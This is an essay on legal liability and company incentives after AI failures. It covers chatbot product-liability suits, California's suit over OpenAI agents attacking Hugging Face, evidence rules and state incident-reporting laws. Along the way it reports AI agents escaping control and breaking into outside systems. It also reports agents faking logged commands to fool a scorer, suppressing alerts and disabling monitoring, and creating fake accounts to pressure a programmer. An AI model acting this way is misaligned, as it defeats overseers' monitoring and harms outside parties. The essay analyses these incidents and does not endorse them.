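The cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In August he approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, and that the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still open. The newest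 suit concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after the GPT-4o update, so the argument that everyone used the same version no longer applies to every case.

Rulings elsewhere have also not decided whether a chatbot was defective. On April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg proceed with a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide. OpenAI had sought dismissal because the family was also suing in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg's decision dealt with that overlap and not with ChatGPT's design.

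OpenAI has blamed the shooter in asking a federal court to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments have also sued. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, on ten counts, including strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general filed coordinated suits on October 14, many of which repeated accusations that states had made against Meta.

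### Why plaintiffs rarely claim a manufacturing defect

Manufacturing defect claims are the easiest to win on paper, because the maker's care is no defense. Lawyers consider them for chatbots, and George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists them beside design and warning claims. But people who used the same weights on working servers all got what OpenAI had built, rather than a faulty copy of it. Someone harmed by a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug could bring such a claim, but would probably not learn of the fault unless the company published a postmortem.

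Plaintiffs also have strategic reasons to claim a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. Their lawyers want to convince a jury that OpenAI knowingly chose engagement over safety, and claiming that the product came out wrong by accident would undercut that argument. Courts also combine cases more readily when the facts are the same. A design claim lets dozens of families share experts and documents, whereas a manufacturing claim might require each family to prove what went wrong on a particular server on a particular day. Since Garcia, plaintiffs have also had a reason to frame every complaint as one about design, because Conway's ruling lets them avoid the argument over speech by doing so.

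### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A research prototype that OpenAI had never sold was mainly responsible for the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws outside product liability. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other covers public nuisances, meaning conditions that endanger the community at large. Bonta therefore doesn't have to fit the agents' behavior into any of the three defect categories.

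OpenAI attributes the attack to misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario, while Bonta attributes it to the company's decisions. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards for testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. At a press conference, he said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

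The two accounts are more similar than they sound. Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable depends on the models' disposition, since he alleges OpenAI knew that they often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish a task. A freak accident would have been much harder to foresee. OpenAI's diagnosis of misalignment therefore helps him, but he has to rebut its use of the word "outlier".

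He has good evidence for that, some of it from OpenAI, which has reported a series of warning signs between May and early July, including the security alert of June 27. OpenAI can reply that nobody predicted hundreds of agents organizing an attack on another company. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact course of events, and the risk of agents breaking into outside systems was fairly obvious by early July.

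Other evidence in the complaint is less relevant to what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those incidents came after the attack, or were minor, they don't show that it was predictable. Bonta also uses two later OpenAI publications, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither was available in July, so they are more relevant to whether a danger still exists, which matters because Bonta wants a court to order changes.

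The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that it promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests. OpenAI has since acknowledged that no system was reading the agents' reasoning during the ExploitGym runs, so if it did promise constant oversight in those terms, the promise is hard to defend.

Bonta is also seeking the profits from the allegedly risky practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000 for each defendant, a small sum for OpenAI, while a million misled users would come to $2.5 billion.

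OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major labs have found. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, which accuses it of obstructing the investigation. The point about other labs is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a risky defense, because a problem that every lab had recognized before July would have been easier to foresee. Some nonprofits have also sued the other labs. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the same competition law, citing incidents that include a false report submitted to the Philadelphia police.

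## How the explanation changes the incentive to fix the cause

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, but companies mostly decide for themselves what to fix after a failure. Their decision depends partly on how much of the future damage they expect to pay for.

Suppose a company's agent has deleted a customer's files, and related failures will cause $40 million in losses unless the company acts. For $1 million it can add a patch that blocks one command, which leaves $36 million of the losses. For $10 million it can retrain the model, which leaves $4 million. (These figures are invented.) If the company bears a share *s* of the losses, patching costs it 1 + 36*s* and retraining costs it 10 + 4*s*, in millions of dollars.

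| Share of losses borne | Cost of patching | Cost of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $37.0 million | $14.0 million |
| 40% | $15.4 million | $11.6 million |
| 20% | $8.2 million | $10.8 million |

The two costs are equal when *s* is 9/32, or about 28%. Below that, the company patches, even though retraining would cost far less for everyone combined. At 20%, doing nothing would cost the company $8 million, slightly less than patching. But a company usually has to be seen to respond to a public failure, and a patch is a cheap way to do that.

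### How a label lowers the share

A company's share of the losses consists of compensation, fines, refunds and lost business. Users and bystanders bear the rest. Suppose the company would bear 40% if everyone understood that its model had a disposition to delete things, and would therefore retrain it. If the company blames user error instead, some of the people harmed will blame themselves, and others will lose in court. If that halves the company's share to 20%, it will patch instead of retraining. Blaming user error saves the company $3.4 million and raises everyone else's losses from $2.4 million to $28.8 million.

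Calling a failure an "isolated bug" can have the same effect. A customer who loses data six months later may not connect the loss with the first incident, and a lawyer will find it harder to show that the company had been warned.

A company can also choose to patch because of an honest mistake. If it bears every loss but believes that related failures will cost only $8 million, it expects to pay the same amount as a company that bears a fifth of $40 million, so it patches too. Making it pay more won't correct that mistake unless the prospect of paying persuades it to investigate. None of the companies discussed here has published figures showing what share of the losses it bears, and no public evidence shows that any of them chose its explanation to save money.

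Some evidence suggests that "user error" often leaves out a developer's decision. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 incidents at work. GPT-5 judged from news reports whether the AI system had a trait that workers didn't want for the task, such as being imaginative when they wanted it to be practical, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait. By this measure, unwanted traits contributed to 83% of the incidents. The paper attributed 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, because surveyed developers preferred the trait that workers disliked. But the survey recruited developers in general, not the people who had built these systems, so the 74% is better evidence of developers' general preferences than of what caused each incident.

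### Repairs as evidence

A company may also hesitate to make a thorough repair because a plaintiff could present it as an admission that the product was defective. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 reduces that fear by barring the use of later repairs to prove a defect.

Since 1997, the federal rule has covered only measures taken after the injury in question. It therefore gives less protection when a failure recurs, because a repair made after one injury comes before the next. In a federal suit over harm caused by ChatGPT in 2026, the rule would not exclude evidence that OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

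California's rule is narrower. Its evidence code bars using later repairs to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, but the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed an accident on an aluminum gearbox, and the court let the jury hear that the maker had since switched to iron. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep a repair out of evidence.

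That is convincing for a company that bears most of the losses. In the example, retraining saves such a company $23 million, far more than the evidence is likely to cost it. But a company that bears 30% of the losses saves only $0.6 million ($11.2 million against $11.8 million). If retraining would add more than that to what it pays on old claims, the company will choose the patch, which is weaker evidence against the original design.

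The difference between the rules matters for the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco because they are in state court. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families could use OpenAI's later changes as evidence of a design defect in their strict liability claims, but not in their negligence claims.

### Postmortems and privilege

Rule 407 protects measures that would have made the injury less likely but doesn't define them further. Courts disagree about how far this protection extends, and many admit an investigation of the cause while excluding the repair that followed. A published postmortem is also the company's own statement, so an opponent can usually use it against the company. The Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* goes further by making a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove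 the defect.

Companies can try to keep an investigation confidential. Attorney–client privilege covers communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, such as an agent's logs, and neither normally covers a postmortem that engineers would have written anyway. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on the causes of a data breach at the bank, finding that the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and several regulators.

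This creates a conflict, because an organization learns from a report by sharing it widely. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who could see the findings, or did without a written report. Interviews can't show how much this weakened security. Similar habits could be especially harmful at an AI company, where the team that investigates an incident may have to convince another team that its reward signal was wrong.

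Writing down a diagnosis gives a company more to hand over in a lawsuit, but it can also help the company defend itself. K&L Gates expects testing records, monitoring signals and change histories to be central evidence in AI cases, and points out that records made at the time also let a company explain why its design was reasonable.

### Which incidents companies must report

Two state laws limit a company's control over what the government learns. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents". The table summarizes the California definition, from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The second column draws on a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, which found that three of the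 four categories don't apply to the Hugging Face attack.

| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission, resulting in death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident) | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No |
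| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such behavior | Possibly |

The definition of a reportable incident doesn't mention "misalignment", so a company's use of the word doesn't affect whether it must report. The first three categories depend on how much harm occurred. The diagnosis matters only for the fourth, because an agent that gives a false account of its actions out of confusion has not obviously used "deceptive techniques".

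OpenAI's agents had faked some of their logged commands, mainly to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that the deception was not aimed at the developer, while a regulator could reply that the scorer was one of the developer's controls. The state sided with OpenAI on the result. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily.

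Later that month OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, quotes the proposed trigger for reporting, which is conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The trigger is sensible because it depends on what the model did and leaves the cause to be determined later, so a company could not avoid reporting by blaming a badly configured sandbox. But the wording is narrow and might not cover the fake accounts that Mythos 5 created to pressure a programmer.

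Even when a company must report an incident, it may not have to diagnose the cause. California asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A draft of the European Union's code of practice went further and called for a "root cause analysis", though Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do one. California also exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information. Confidentiality makes candor less risky for the company, but it also keeps customers and injured people from learning anything new, so the report does little to raise the share of losses that the company bears.

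New York's lawmakers addressed one way a developer could use its diagnosis to delay reporting an incident. In December 2025, the governor's memo on the bill gave developers 72 hours from having "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer could have postponed its report by postponing that determination. The final version also starts the clock when the developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). However, the governor's terms let companies distinguish what was under their own control from what was under a third party's, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*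 (2025). That may be fair to companies, but it also encourages them to shift blame in their first reports.

The diagnosis probably matters more under other parts of SB 53. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company that blames a misconfigured network may think it has nothing to add to the summary, but it would struggle to leave out a finding that its model tends to break out of sandboxes. The law also requires companies to follow their own published safety frameworks, whose wording they choose. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

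SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest early mistake about the cause would probably not violate it. Penalties under the RAISE Act go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example, the company saved $3.4 million by using the misleading label, which is more than either maximum, and it might never be caught.

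### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets them present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reports no known case of a defendant winning with the argument the bill forbids. It gives a Canadian example of an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

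Two business groups opposed AB 316 because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses remain. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do, or blame "user error", such as a customer giving the agent too much access. The bill may make blaming user error slightly more attractive because it removes an alternative. One of its supporters conceded that it does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

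Companies are free to blame the model in public statements. In reply to California's suit, an OpenAI spokesman described the problem as "misaligned model activity", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The phrase may be accurate, but it leaves out the people who chose the rewards and kept the tests running. An explanation that stops at misalignment can deflect blame just as "user error" can. It is most useful when the company traces the disposition to the training decision behind it, as OpenAI partly did in its August account of the attack.

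### Evidence on blame and learning

The cost example assumes that explanations change how people react, which researchers who study corporate crises have tested. *Restoring Reputations in Times of Crisis* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke, 2010) surveyed 316 consumers about a crisis, varying its cause and the company's response. Preventable crises did more damage to the company's reputation than accidents or crises in which the company was itself a victim. Apologetic responses repaired it best, and the benefit of a response did not depend significantly on the cause. Researchers in this field usually class a technical fault as an accident and a human error as preventable, so calling a failure a "bug" should damage a company's reputation less than saying "we made a bad decision". However, the study measured people's opinions after they had read about a crisis, and such opinions are only loosely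 related to lawsuits or lost sales.

Blaming software can also help a company. In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi report eight experiments in which consumers judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. This difference shrank when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, did subjective work or interacted with customers. All four are true of chatbots, so AI companies may gain less from this explanation than an airline would from blaming a faulty pricing system.

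A different kind of experiment supports the "user error" explanation. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes*, asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the person. The PocketOS deletion and Amazon's outage also involved errors on both sides, since an agent made a bad choice and a person had left a permission too broad. But those victims lost data or access to a service, and people may judge such losses differently from a death on the road.

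Companies have a further reason to call a failure isolated. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on AI used by governments. Participants generalized one AI system's mistake to other AI systems more than they generalized one person's mistake to other people. If the same holds for commercial models, admitting to a disposition could reduce a company's sales of products that don't have it.

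None of these experiments measured whether a company fixed anything. The closest evidence comes from car recalls. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) compared voluntary recalls in the US auto industry with those that regulators ordered. Carmakers learned more from the voluntary recalls, as measured by a reduction in later ordered recalls. The paper attributes this at least partly to shallower learning after an order.

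This suggests that forcing a company to accept a diagnosis may produce only a superficial repair. But well-run carmakers may both issue more voluntary recalls and build better cars, which would create the same pattern even if companies learned no more from voluntary recalls than from forced ones. Carmakers also volunteered knowing that a regulator could order a recall if they didn't, while AI companies that investigate themselves often face a weaker threat.

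### When a narrower diagnosis is better

Investigators who look hard for misalignment will sometimes mistake a model's confusion for it, and retraining a model to fix a problem it doesn't have wastes money. Suppose the company in the example bears all the losses but doesn't know the cause. With probability *q*, the model has a disposition, and the costs are those given earlier. Otherwise the fault is isolated and the patch fixes it. The expected cost is 1 + 36*q* for patching and 10 + 4*q* for retraining, so retraining is cheaper only when *q* is above about 28%.

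At a probability of 20%, the company should patch, at an expected cost of $8.2 million. If a test could reveal the cause with certainty, the company would retrain only when necessary, and its expected cost would fall to $3.6 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $4.6 million for the test. A company that bears only 20% of the losses would patch whatever the test found, so the test is worth nothing to it. Bearing a low share of the losses therefore weakens a company's incentive to find the cause as well as to repair it.

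Operational fixes also tend to work sooner. If the $40 million in losses is spread evenly over a year and retraining takes six months, half the losses will occur before the new model is ready. For a company that bears all the losses, retraining alone then costs $32 million, patching alone $37 million, and doing both $31 million. Patching now and retraining as well is cheapest, but a company is less likely to do both if its explanation allows for only one cause.

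The example also assumes that the patch works poorly. If a $1 million change to permissions left only $4 million of losses, it would be better for the company than retraining, whatever its share of the losses. Amazon's peer review requirement may be this kind of repair for its own systems.

Engineers also object to looking for someone to blame because it can discourage staff from reporting problems early. Many software companies therefore write "blameless" postmortems, which examine how a system allowed a mistake and avoid accusing the person who made it. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found that the better-led units had higher recorded error rates, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss mistakes. Evidence from eight units is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume that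 the AI company that discloses the most incidents is the most dangerous.

A company can protect an employee from blame and still have to pay for the failure. Its postmortem can report that the company rewarded the wrong behavior without naming the engineer. xAI instead blamed an unnamed employee for Grok's fixation on South Africa.

Aviation law separates accident investigation from liability more strictly. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its view of their probable cause, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Injured people can still sue and use much of the underlying factual evidence. SB 53 exempts AI incident reports from public-records requests but has no similar ban on using them in court.
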